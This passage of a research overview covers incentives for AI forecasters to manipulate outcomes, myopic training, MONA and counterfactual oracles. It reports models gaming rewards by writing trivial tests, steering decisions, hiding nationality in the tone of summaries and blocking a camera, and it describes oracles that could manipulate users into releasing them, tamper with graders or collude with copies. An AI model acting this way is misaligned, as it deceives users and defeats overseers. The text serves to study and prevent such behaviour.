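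- Suppose both report 0.6 for B. The company launches B, and both are wrong by 0.35. Either could lower their report to 0.25 and the company would still launch B, because it believes the other forecaster. The honest one would gain about 0.12.

In each case someone can gain by telling the truth, so the lie is unstable. The general proof applies the same reasoning to any number of actions, outcomes and forecasters. It also uses the fact that nobody can expect more than 0 in a stable arrangement, because someone else would then expect less than 0.

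A company that is reluctant to ignore the less favourable of two forecasts can average them, provided its preferences satisfy a standard condition that maximising expected utility meets. It can also pick one forecaster at random and follow that forecaster's advice. In all these versions, forecasters have no strict reason to be accurate about actions the company doesn't take, although if one makes an extreme error about such an action, a rival can sometimes get that action chosen and profit from it.

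If the company wants reliable forecasts of the runners-up too, it can choose at random among only the actions it is willing to take, whereas Chen and colleagues' scheme requires giving even a disastrous action some chance of being chosen. Hudson also proposes always choosing an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. In theory, this makes honesty about every action strictly best, but the slightest noise in the forecasts would make the company's choice unrelated to what it wants.

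Hudson also proves that a symmetric score can guarantee good decisions and honest forecasts, whatever the decision-maker's preferences, only if it has this zero-sum form, apart from an added term that depends only on the rivals' reports. A developer who wants honest conditional forecasts from competing models is therefore unlikely to get the right incentive by accident.

### Private knowledge and collusion

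The main theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Without this assumption, forecasters have a different incentive to steer decisions. An honest forecaster's expected quadratic score exceeds a rival's by the square of the rival's error, so each forecaster wants the company to take the action whose outcome the rival predicts least accurately.

Suppose the rival knows nothing and reports 0.5 for both products, and the company averages the two forecasts. If the informed forecaster is honest, the company launches A. The rival happens to be right about A, so the informed forecaster earns nothing. If the informed forecaster reports 0.2 for A, the averages are 0.35 for A and 0.375 for B. The company launches B, the rival is wrong by 0.25, and the informed forecaster expects to gain 0.06. The trader in the decision market talked down the better developer for the same reason.

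Using two copies of one model makes it more likely that the forecasters share their knowledge, but it also makes collusion easier. Their combined payment is always zero, so colluding can neither raise nor lower it. If both report 0.2 for A, each expects 0, just as if both had been honest. The lie is unstable only because either forecaster could expect to earn 0.09 by abandoning it while the other does not. That gain may not be enough to prevent collusion if both have an outside interest in the launch of B. And if each copy expects the other to give the same answer as it does, neither expects to gain by changing its own.

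Coordination can sometimes support honesty, however. With three or more forecasters and averaged forecasts, one honest forecaster may be unable to move the average far enough to change the decision. In the preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) proves that the guarantee of honesty holds again if groups can change their reports together, because the others can correct a dishonest forecast and gain by doing so.

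### Training out manipulation

Hudson tested zero-sum training in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probability of each outcome under each action. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences read the forecasts and usually took one of the actions that looked best.

Hudson trained the forecasting models with the log score and deliberately gave them a reason to manipulate the decision. The training updates accounted for how changing a forecast would affect both its accuracy and the decision. Ordinary training omits the effect on the decision. Hudson argues that a model trained that way could still come to exploit this effect, for example by searching for the forecast with the highest expected score, or because developers keep the models that prove most accurate in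 use.

The first experiment compared this training with two zero-sum versions. In one, the model competed against a fixed copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. He updated each forecast while holding the other fixed.

Without the zero-sum score, the model became the most accurate of the three about the actions the decision-maker took, because it steered the decision-maker towards predictable ones. Its average accuracy over all eight actions rose at first, then fell sharply at about the time the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy over all actions and the decision-maker's results kept rising.

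The manipulation reinforced itself. When the model forecast an action badly, training updates pushed it to make that action look unattractive, so the decision-maker would avoid it. The updates also discouraged corrections that would have made the decision-maker more likely to choose that action. A developer who measured accuracy only on the chosen actions would have preferred the manipulative model.

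In the second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate and tried to train it to stop. One treatment removed the incentive by leaving the forecast's effect on the decision out of the updates, which resembles training on historical data. Competition against an identical copy had almost the same effect, as expected, because the two methods produce nearly identical updates. Competition between two slightly different forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more completely, and gave the decision-maker better results. Its advantage was statistically significant over removing the incentive, but not over competition against an identical copy.

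The reason for this advantage is uncertain. The 2024 preprint suggests that the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions during training. The published version suggests instead that small differences between the forecasts give the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get a neglected action chosen. The main results did not change much when Hudson averaged the forecasts, replaced the log score with the quadratic score, used more than two forecasters, limited the choice to above-average actions, or first trained the models on historical data.

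These experiments show that the zero-sum score works as a training signal in a simple setting. They provide less evidence about competition between models with different information, because both forecasts always came from the same network. They also can't show how a model that deliberately plans its reports would behave, since the models here only followed the training updates.

### Scoring only the error

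Boeken and colleagues' penalty for inaccurate public forecasts, an estimate of the squared error alone, also works for conditional forecasts. With a single forecaster, it applies to the forecast for the action taken. In the example of the suspicious board, the honest forecast of 90% leads to the launch of A and an expected penalty of 0. The forecast of 85% leads to the launch of B and an expected penalty of 0.0025. The forecaster no longer gains from getting the more predictable product launched, so even a small lie about the chosen action isn't worthwhile. This holds however the board decides, provided that an accurate forecast exists. Unlike Chen and colleagues' reweighting, the penalty doesn't require the company to know the probability of each choice.

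The method requires repeated outcomes because no payment based on a single yes-or-no result can have an expected value equal to the squared error (p − r)² for every p. For a given report r, the expected payment is p × (payment after yes) + (1 − p) × (payment after no), which is linear in p, whereas the squared error is quadratic. Two independent results are enough because the chance that both are yes is p², which provides the quadratic term.

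Boeken and colleagues estimate the penalty for a forecast from n results of the action. They take the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency x, then subtract x(1 − x)/(n − 1) to correct for the frequency's random scatter around the true chance. Suppose a company launches A in ten similar towns after a forecast of 0.5, and A succeeds in six. The estimated penalty is 0.01 − 0.24/9 ≈ −0.017. A single estimate can be negative, but over many repetitions the average equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. More results make the payment less noisy but don't change the incentive.

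This repair gives the forecaster no reason to tell the truth about an action that the company rejects. In the first example, the forecaster expects a penalty of 0 whether it reports honestly and the company takes A, or it understates A and the company takes B. It no longer benefits from steering the company towards B, but it has no reason to avoid doing so. In Hudson's scheme, a rival could profit by exposing the lie. The forecaster has a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if there is some chance that the company will take each one.

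An online shop choosing between two page designs could easily use this method, because thousands of visitors will see whichever design it picks. But with that many visitors, it could also show each design to half of them and measure the difference directly.

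## Predictors that distort one forecast to make later ones easier

A forecaster can improve its score by influencing the event it is forecasting. If it makes many forecasts, it can also gain by influencing events it will forecast later, and it may accept a worse score on one forecast to make later ones easier. Whether training teaches a model to do this depends largely on whether the training method credits later scores to earlier forecasts.

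### Which forecast gets the credit

Suppose a newspaper's AI forecasts on Monday whether bank A will fail and on Tuesday whether bank B will. Bank A has a 70% chance of failing whatever the newspaper prints. Bank B has a 50% chance, but a Monday forecast of 90% for bank A would frighten bank B's depositors and raise bank B's chance of failing to 80%. The table gives the expected quadratic scores if Tuesday's forecast is honest.

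| Monday's forecast | Monday's score | Tuesday's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.59 |

Both scores are strictly proper, but the AI gets a higher total by exaggerating on Monday. Adding up scores was safe for correlated questions because no report could change the probability of another event, but here Monday's report does. The same problem arises if a forecast affects which questions come next. A platform that assigns harder questions to its most accurate forecasters, and pays them by total score, gives them a reason to make early mistakes.

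Credit assignment is the part of a training method that determines which outputs a reward reinforces. Many methods credit an output with its own reward plus the rewards that follow, multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. In the example, exaggerating reduces the reward by 0.04 on Monday and increases it by 0.09 on Tuesday, so training favours exaggerating if γ is above about 0.44. Myopic training sets γ to 0, so it rewards Monday's forecast only for Monday's score, which makes 0.70 the best report.

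### Testing whether training is really myopic

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built simple tests of whether supposedly myopic training stays myopic. Auto-induced distributional shifts are changes that a model causes in its own future inputs. An incentive to cause them is hidden if acting on it would improve performance but the learning algorithm does not lead the model to do so. They worried that a developer might change the algorithm and unknowingly cause the model to act on the incentive.

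In the prediction test, a model predicts two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Both numbers average 0, so 0 is the best prediction for each. The first number has a variance of σ² and the second a variance of 1. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number's variance falls to zero at the next step, so a prediction of 0 for it will be exactly right.

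Predicting just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the second number from 1 to about 1.25, but removes an expected squared error of σ² from the next step. The distortion therefore reduces the total discounted loss when γσ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1 and later losses count in full, a model that always predicts just above 0.5 reduces its average loss per step from 2 to about 1.25.

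Ordinary gradient descent passed this test. Its updates depend on how far each prediction was from the number that appeared, so they pull both predictions towards 0. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the models often learned to predict more than 0.5. A copy that predicts more than 0.5 has a smaller loss at the next step, so selection tends to duplicate it.

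The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives the agent's reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A myopic agent should defect, so cooperation counts as failure in this test. Agents trained with a basic policy gradient that counted only the immediate reward learned to defect. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, many agents cooperated.

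One reason is that selection can act over a longer period than the training it supervises. To check this, the researchers replaced the selection step with a second policy gradient that maximised total reward over several rounds. Agents again learned to cooperate, but only when the total covered more than one round.

Population-based training caused cooperation even when it selected agents after every round, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting earns 0.5 once and −0.5 in each later round, while agents that keep cooperating earn 0. An agent's present move is correlated with its past moves, and each round's reward depends on both. Selection therefore tends to replace established defectors with cooperators, even though it never adds up rewards over time.

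The same correlation can mislead Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. An agent records most of its rewards for cooperating after it has already cooperated, and most of its rewards for defecting after it has already defected. In 10 of 30 runs that counted only immediate rewards, the agent cooperated most of the time, and it still did so in runs of 50,000 steps. But this happened only with an artificial start, which gave the agent a false memory of a bad result from defecting and a first round that followed cooperation. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect.

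### Recommenders that changed their users

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news website with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a recommender predicted which article a user would click and put an article at the top of the page. Seeing the top article increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by learning what users wanted, by changing their interests, or by driving away those who were hard to predict.

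Population-based training, which selected recommenders by accuracy, raised accuracy faster than ordinary training did. It also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and interests changed more overall. The website usually ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Selection increased these changes among recommenders with an accuracy above 60% but reduced them among weaker ones, presumably because the weaker ones were not yet good enough to benefit from more predictable users.

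The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the models through separate copies of the environment. A model that sacrifices its own score to make an environment easier then helps the next model placed there, and so falls behind that rival. In both simple tests, swapping reduced the undesired behaviour to close to the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was populations of ten with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also prevented Q-learning agents from cooperating most of the time.

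Swapping did not work on the simulated website. With population-based training, it had no clear effect on how fast or how far users changed, and with ordinary training it mainly made learning harder. The likely reason is that users' interests diverged across the copies of the website, so each swap moved a recommender away from the users it had adapted to. Real environments would probably diverge in the same way.

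These experiments used tiny models, and the researchers deliberately built the incentive into each environment. The results are good evidence that a change in the training method can reveal a hidden incentive, but they give little idea of how often this happens in practice.

### Closer tests with language models

Language models can change their own future inputs. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) examines how a model can shift the tasks that people attempt later in a conversation or in new ones. A model could therefore distort one forecast to make later ones easier, but this doesn't show that training rewards doing so.

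*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the incentive, although its models wrote code instead of forecasts. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then a program to solve it. Another language model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, and the program's reward depended on how many tests it passed. Writing easy tests therefore made the next step easier, much as distorting a forecast can make the next question easier.

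When training credited the tests with the program's later reward, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on better ones that the researchers had held back. When training credited each step only with its own reward, the total reward was lower but the programs did better on the held-back tests. The researchers ran each version ten times. The model tried writing trivial tests in both versions, but training reinforced this only when it credited the tests with the later reward.

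The setting was somewhat artificial because the model was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Still, the result confirms in a language model that identical rewards can produce different behaviour depending on how far back the training method assigns credit.

Purely myopic training gives a model no reason to do useful groundwork. MONA therefore adds a reward for steps that an overseer expects to be useful later, which the overseer must judge without observing their results. In one experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. With whole-episode rewards, it learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. Myopic training prevented this. But the model learned to do it again when each summary was rewarded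 according to the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it, because that reward, though immediate, already included the later result.

How much this reduces performance depends on the overseer's quality. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, revisited a small grid world from the original paper, in which an agent can block a camera and collect a reward twice. In the original data, ordinary reinforcement learning produced this behaviour 91.5% of the time and MONA with a perfect overseer never did. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, the best agent never exploited the camera either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. The agent's training was very short, so this is weak evidence about what a learned overseer could eventually achieve.

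### Training that leads to fixed points

Myopic training removes the reward for making later questions easier, but it can still reward a forecast for influencing its own outcome, depending on how the training update treats that outcome. Treutlein and Hudson work out which training methods reward this influence.

In the earlier bank-run example, publishing a forecast of r makes the true chance of a run 0.56 + 0.2r. The only accurate report is 0.70, but 0.77 has the highest expected quadratic score. Suppose a developer repeatedly publishes a forecast for many similar banks and retrains the model to report the observed frequency of runs. Starting from 0.50, the reports become 0.66, 0.692 and 0.698, and approach 0.70. Each retraining fits the model to outcomes that have already happened, so it doesn't compare the scores that different reports would have earned.

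A stop-gradient has the same effect within a single calculation. A gradient measures how much the score would change if the report changed slightly, and a stop-gradient tells the training software to treat some quantity as constant. If the software holds the true chance fixed, the gradient of the expected score is

g′(r) · (f(r) − r),

where, as before, f(r) is the true chance, g is the slope of the score's curve and g′ is how sharply the curve bends. For the quadratic and log scores, this is zero only when the report is accurate. If the gradient passes through the outcome, it gains the term g(r) · f′(r), the reward for influence. In the example, this term is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 at the accurate report, so training pushes the report upwards until it reaches 0.77.

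Developers often apply the stop-gradient without intending to. When a model learns from observed outcomes, ordinary gradient descent calculates how the score would change if the report changed but the recorded yes or no stayed the same. On average, this equals the gradient with the true chance held fixed. A policy gradient instead tries various reports and reinforces those that scored well on the outcomes that followed. If reports of 0.77 make runs more predictable, they score better, and training favours them. Q-learning would also settle on 0.77, since it would learn the average score each report earns.

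When several reports are accurate, retraining can lead to one that doesn't have the highest score. In one version of the newspaper example, the accurate reports are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.9 scores highest. If the true chance given a report r is r − 1.5(r − 0.2)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9), repeated retraining leads to 0.2 from any starting report below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any above it, so the starting report determines whether the bank is likely to survive. Retraining removes the pressure towards predictable outcomes, but it doesn't favour good ones.

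Repeated retraining also doesn't always converge. If it starts near an accurate report, it settles there when the true chance changes by less than the report does, in either direction. In a version of the Covid example, the chance of an outbreak falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The accurate forecast is 0.5, but retraining from 0.49 gives 0.55, then 0.25, then 1, and then alternates between 0 and 1. Small gradient steps with the outcome held fixed settle at 0.5 instead. They fail only when the public's response is so strongly self-fulfilling that the true chance moves further than the report in the same direction.

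The following table summarises which kinds of influence each method can reward.

| Training method | Influence on the forecast's own outcome | Influence on later scores |
|---|---|---|
| Any method on fixed historical questions and outcomes | No | No |
| Gradient descent on new outcomes, each held fixed | No | No |
| Policy gradient on the immediate score | Yes | No |
| Policy gradient on the whole episode's score | Yes | Yes |
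| Selecting models by their scores in use | Yes | Yes |

The last row applies to ordinary product decisions as well as to population-based training. If forecasts influence outcomes, a company that runs several forecasters and keeps the one with the best live record is selecting partly for that influence. It can avoid this by comparing the forecasters on questions whose outcomes none of them could have affected.

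### One event forecast on several dates

These choices arise in AlphaBet, a current forecasting system trained on 1,028 events with 3 to 10 forecast dates each. All the forecasts of one event share its final outcome, but this is harmless for the same reason that correlation was. Ye and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are optimal under the explicit assumption that the model's behaviour doesn't affect the questions, dates, articles or outcomes, which is true of archived events.

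Training on several dates for each event, rather than one, lowered the error on the Forecast-Dojo questions from 0.668 to 0.626. The benefit was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed.

In one version of AlphaBet, the model can still affect its own later inputs. It keeps a notebook of its current probabilities, the evidence it has found and its open questions. On the next date it starts a new conversation and sees only the notebook. The update for each date credits everything the model wrote on that date with that date's score alone, so a note gets no credit for improving a later forecast.

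The notebook didn't reduce the error, which was 0.630 with it and 0.626 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Each training step took about 2.3 times as long with the notebook. On FutureX, where the researchers tested both versions without a notebook, the errors were 0.545 and 0.528. Ye and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the missing credit across dates, which they leave to future work. Another possibility is that notes have little value when the model can search the whole archive again on every date.

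If notes were credited with later scores, the model could learn which facts to keep, which sources repeat one another and which open questions are worth pursuing. It could also learn to save effort for later if developers replaced the present allowance for each date with a single research budget for the whole event. But the probability in the notebook has to match the forecast the model submits, so credit for good notes could distort the forecasts.

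Suppose the evidence supports 0.8 on two successive dates, but the model habitually moves any probability in its notes halfway to 0.5. If it honestly reports 0.8 on the first date, it reports 0.65 on the second, for a total squared error of 0.0225 relative to 0.8. If it instead reports 0.86 on the first date, it reports 0.68 on the second, and the total falls to 0.0036 + 0.0144 = 0.018. Whole-episode credit therefore favours exaggerating the first forecast to offset the habit in the second. Training would also weaken the habit directly, so the distortion might be temporary, but it would mislead anyone who used the first forecast in the meantime.

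A developer could reduce this risk by rewarding the notebook text for later scores and each submitted probability only for its own score. The software would have to either copy the probabilities into the notebook itself or leave them out, so that the model could not use them as a message to itself. This separation is incomplete, because the same reasoning produces both the forecast and the notes. The model could also learn to slant how it words its evidence, as the loan model did with its summaries.

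As in MONA, the developer could instead have an overseer rate each note for its likely usefulness without seeing the later scores. This would keep the training myopic, but the notes could only become as good as the overseer's judgement. With archived events, that limit may be unnecessary, since the model can't change the outcomes and a note that improves later forecasts is usually a good note. The case for overseer ratings is stronger once the system learns from live forecasts that people read.

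### How influence-seeking could arise anyway

A model could come to exploit the effects of its forecasts even after the reward for influence is removed. Hudson lists four ways this could happen even if no gradient passes through those effects.

Of the four, the experiments by Krueger and colleagues directly tested only selection. Hudson counts both population-based training and economic competition as forms of selection. If customers choose forecasters by their track records, those whose forecasts happen to make events more predictable will gain customers, even if nobody intended this.

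Developers might also build powerful models by a process other than gradient-based updating. The guarantees about stop-gradients would then not apply, and developers would have to work out what the new process rewards.

A model could also run its own search by predicting the score each of several possible forecasts would get and outputting the one with the best predicted score. If its predictions account for the public's reaction to each forecast, it will choose 0.77 over 0.70 in the bank-run example, even if every training update held the outcome fixed. Developers might add such a search to improve accuracy, or the model might learn to do it because searching helped on ordinary questions.

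The remaining route to this distortion is generalisation from historical data. On past events, a model that reports the probability its evidence supports gives the same answers as a model that reports whatever will score best, so training can't distinguish between them. They diverge only when the model has evidence that people will read its forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson think a model trained on historical data may never learn to optimise outcomes, because doing so brings no advantage during training. That is plausible for a model that learns only to match its forecasts to its beliefs, but less plausible for one that already reasons about how to get high scores.

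The example of the two banks suggests a way to tell an honest model from one that plans for its total score. A researcher could tell a model that bank A has a 70% chance of failing, explain how bank B's depositors would react to a published forecast of 90% for bank A, and say that the model will forecast bank B the next day. An honest model would report 70% whether or not the newspaper planned to publish the forecast. A model planning for its total score would report 90%, but only if the depositors were going to read it.

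## Predictive models used as oracles

An oracle is an AI system that people use only to answer questions or make predictions. Some researchers think a very capable oracle would be safer than an equally capable agent, a system that acts to achieve goals. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both make success more likely. A predictor needs no such goal, since it only has to match its answers to the evidence, and people decide what to do with them. An early paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, described oracles as safer than general AIs but still "not particularly safe", because people can fall for manipulative answers or come to depend on the system.

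Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat large language models as predictors of this kind. The prompt sets the situation in which the predicted text is supposed to have appeared. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they labelled the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote a report presented as a full solution. Hubinger and colleagues hope to get useful research by prompting a model to predict what skilled people would write in favourable conditions.

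They advise against asking a model to predict what other AIs would write. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by people in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022. Similarly, a model asked for brilliant research could predict, and so imitate, a powerful AI that is trying to deceive its readers.

Their proposal also assumes that the model makes each prediction as accurate as possible and does not use it to make other predictions easier. Scoring the model on accuracy could undermine that assumption.

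### How accuracy could become a goal

In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company builds a general prediction machine, and the characters come to worry that it could make self-fulfilling prophecies. Hudson and Treutlein (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People would buy if it forecast a rise and sell if it forecast a fall, moving prices in the forecast direction, so either forecast would be accurate.

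A predictor that sought a high score would choose whichever future is easiest to predict. Suppose it answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about a city's next year, each with even odds. Honest forecasts would earn a total quadratic score of about 750. If its answers could push the city into a routine so rigid that every outcome was certain, it would earn 1,000. Hudson and Treutlein point out that because life is chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones where everyone is dead or controlled by a hostile AI. Such a predictor would also often have reason to give false forecasts, since the best-scoring report is usually not a fixed point. Zero-sum scoring can remove the incentive to steer when several predictors advise on one decision, but an oracle may be a single system that answers all kinds of questions.

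### The case that ordinary training is harmless

All of this assumes that the predictor seeks a high score, but training on past data may never produce such a predictor. Forecasts cannot change recorded outcomes, so a model that looked for ways to influence events would gain nothing and would use capacity that could have improved its forecasts. As the first section explained, a model can also learn to forecast well without considering its score.

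In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, John Maxwell (2019) argued that a predictor's model of the world might include a famous machine called the Predict-O-Matic, but nothing in particular would lead the predictor to identify that machine with itself. A trained model would have to learn how it works by observation, as people do with their own brains. To exploit the effect of its forecast, the model would also need the forecast as an input while still computing it. It could learn that its earlier forecasts had backfired, but that information wouldn't include the forecast it was about to make. Maxwell offered a $100 prize for a good account of how Demski's machine would go wrong despite arguments like these.

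Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models. If the data force a predictor to model itself, it could store the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in its picture of the world, but using the same machinery for both is simpler. The model then in effect identifies itself with the machine it describes. Maxwell answered that recognising two things as alike doesn't require recognising them as one, just as you can expect every stapler to work the same way without believing that there is only one stapler.

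Demski pointed out that forecasts can become self-fulfilling even if the learning algorithm never searches for self-fulfilling ones. If someone often asks the model what they will do next and tends to follow its answer, their behaviour becomes more regular, the model learns the new pattern, and the forecasts that work best as suggestions persist.

Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, argued that training would favour fixed points if the predictor kept learning from outcomes its own forecasts had affected. The retraining example in the previous section, which ended at the accurate forecast of a bank run, fits this view. But Finnveden agreed that a model probably wouldn't favour fixed points if developers trained it only on data it couldn't affect and then froze it.

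### What past data leave open

Hudson and Treutlein argue that past data can't settle the question even for a frozen model, because that data contains no case in which the model's forecast changed the outcome.

Suppose a bank has a 60% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. If a newspaper publishes a forecast of r, the chance becomes 0.35 + 0.5r. A model trained on banks that had no public forecasts could have learned any of three rules.

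| Learned rule | Report | Chance of a run after publication | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what happens if nobody reads the forecast | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Predict what happens once people read it | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Give the forecast with the highest expected score | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

All three rules fit the training data equally well, so which one the model learns depends on the kinds of solutions the training method tends to find. Maxwell's arguments make the third rule unlikely for a system that has only matched forecasts to outcomes, but they are weaker for a language model that already reasons about scores.

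Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every effect of its prediction when choosing what to predict. They consider this ideal for safety but know of no training method that makes it more likely. Asking an oracle about an imaginary world does not ensure that it is consequence-blind. Similarly, a person arguing about whether Harry Potter could beat Superman in a fight may still pick the answer that will impress their friends.

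Hubinger and colleagues consider asking a predictor only about times before it existed, which its answers can't affect. But the model might take its own existence as given and predict only histories that lead to it. Other AIs in the predicted world might also try to anticipate its answers, which would give those answers an indirect effect. They conclude that developers would probably have to ask about worlds with no powerful AI.

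### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a training scheme under which the first rule in the table scores best. They deliberately assume the worst, which is an extremely intelligent oracle that seeks reward and has at least one possible answer that would get its users to release it. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

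1. A user asks about something that a computer can check later, such as whether the bank will suffer a run by December.
2. The oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will read the answer.
3. With a small probability, say 1%, the system hides the answer for good. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. An automated grader waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper score.
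4. Otherwise, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer.

In the bank example, a report of r has an expected reward of

0.01 × [1 − 0.6 × 0.4 − (0.6 − r)²].

The chance of a run in this formula is 0.6 whatever the oracle reports, because nobody reads the report in the only case that earns a reward. The predictability term is again constant, so the best report is 0.6. The original proof assumed that the report doesn't affect the outcome, and erasure makes that assumption true whenever the grader scores an answer. An answer that tricked people into releasing the oracle would earn nothing, because people read answers only after the reward is fixed at 0.

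The same approach can work without a reward-seeking agent. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Stuart Armstrong, 2019) describes a version for a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence.

### What the hidden answers cost

With a 1% erasure rate, the developers need 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, and a forecast about next year takes a year to score. A higher rate provides more data but hides more of the answers that users wanted. In the online discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, one participant worried that the many zero rewards would also distort learning. Another replied that developers could skip the update whenever people read the answer.

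The developers could train on past data first and use erasures only to keep the oracle up to date. Unlike questions from an archive, those scored through erasures are a fair sample of what people ask now, because the system chooses erasures at random after the oracle has answered.

The answers also predict what would happen if nobody saw them, so they can be wrong once users do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the forecast. When investors did see it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

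Sometimes the hidden-world answer is more useful than an accurate one. In the Covid example, where a forecast above one half triggers distancing, no public forecast can be accurate. If the government does nothing without a forecast, an outbreak is certain in the hidden world, so the oracle reports 1. The government then imposes distancing, which prevents the outbreak. The warning was correct about the hidden world, but anyone who compared it with the actual outcome would think the oracle had failed.

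Questions about actions need more care. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, the answer is informative only if doctors try the treatment when an erasure occurs.

A more serious problem is that users who lose an answer will be tempted to ask again. Suppose the newspaper responds to an erasure by asking a second oracle and publishing its answer. The first oracle then scores best by predicting the outcome after the second one's forecast is published. If the second reports 0.60, the first should report 0.65. If a third oracle will be asked when the second's answer is erased, the second should report 0.65 and the first 0.675, ignoring the small chance of repeated erasures. As more oracles are added, the first report approaches 0.70, the fixed point that the design was meant to avoid.

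Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking another oracle the same question after an erasure. Hudson and Treutlein point out that people may rephrase the question, and that another company may have its own oracle. If OpenAI and DeepMind each asked a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors, each oracle's forecast would depend on the other's published forecast, and only fixed points would be stable.

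Copies of an oracle might also cooperate without communicating. According to a LessWrong comment on the oracle paper, an oracle could favour answers that help release all future oracles if it took its own choice as evidence that the others would do the same. The guarantee therefore requires an oracle that cares only about its reward for the current question.

The grader has to be secure as well. One participant in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* objected that the design only moves the problem to the grader. A superintelligent oracle might find a way to tamper with the grader, and people couldn't check because they have agreed not to look at the answer. Another participant feared that an oracle with little feedback might produce a dangerous message by chance, although others thought this extremely unlikely because nothing in the training pushes the oracle towards such messages.

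Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of harmless answers. This guards against persuasive messages but not against self-fulfilling forecasts, because people read each answer before the outcome is known.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The counterfactual oracle is meant to make a reward-seeking system safe, whereas Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators want to train a predictor that never develops goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) set out a formal safety case for its central component, the Predictor. LawZero, a nonprofit that promotes the approach, published *The Case for Scientist AI*, which contrasts the Predictor with today's assistants. Developers train those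 assistants to please users and so, in effect, to choose what they say by its consequences.

The Predictor takes a statement and some background information and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a prior over possible causal models of the world and a fixed set of data. The posterior can be wrong if the data are poor, but it is not strategic, because its calculation does not include the effects of an answer.

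Most text records what somebody said, which may not be true. Before training, software would therefore rewrite a claim from the Flat Earth Society's website, for example, as a record that the Society made the claim, and keep the claim itself as a separate statement whose truth is unknown. Users could then ask how likely the claim is to be true instead of what a person would write about it. A second model, the Explainer, would propose unobserved facts that might account for the data, and the Predictor would estimate their probabilities.

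The training loss reaches zero only when every answer matches the posterior, much as a strictly proper score has a single best report. Bengio and colleagues also require training to be consequence-invariant, which informally means that the effects of deployed predictions must never influence which Predictor the training produces. Developers can't reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers or keep the version with the best record in deployment. They may add observed effects to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records. Stop-gradients are one suggested way to keep predictions about the future from distorting the model's beliefs about the past.

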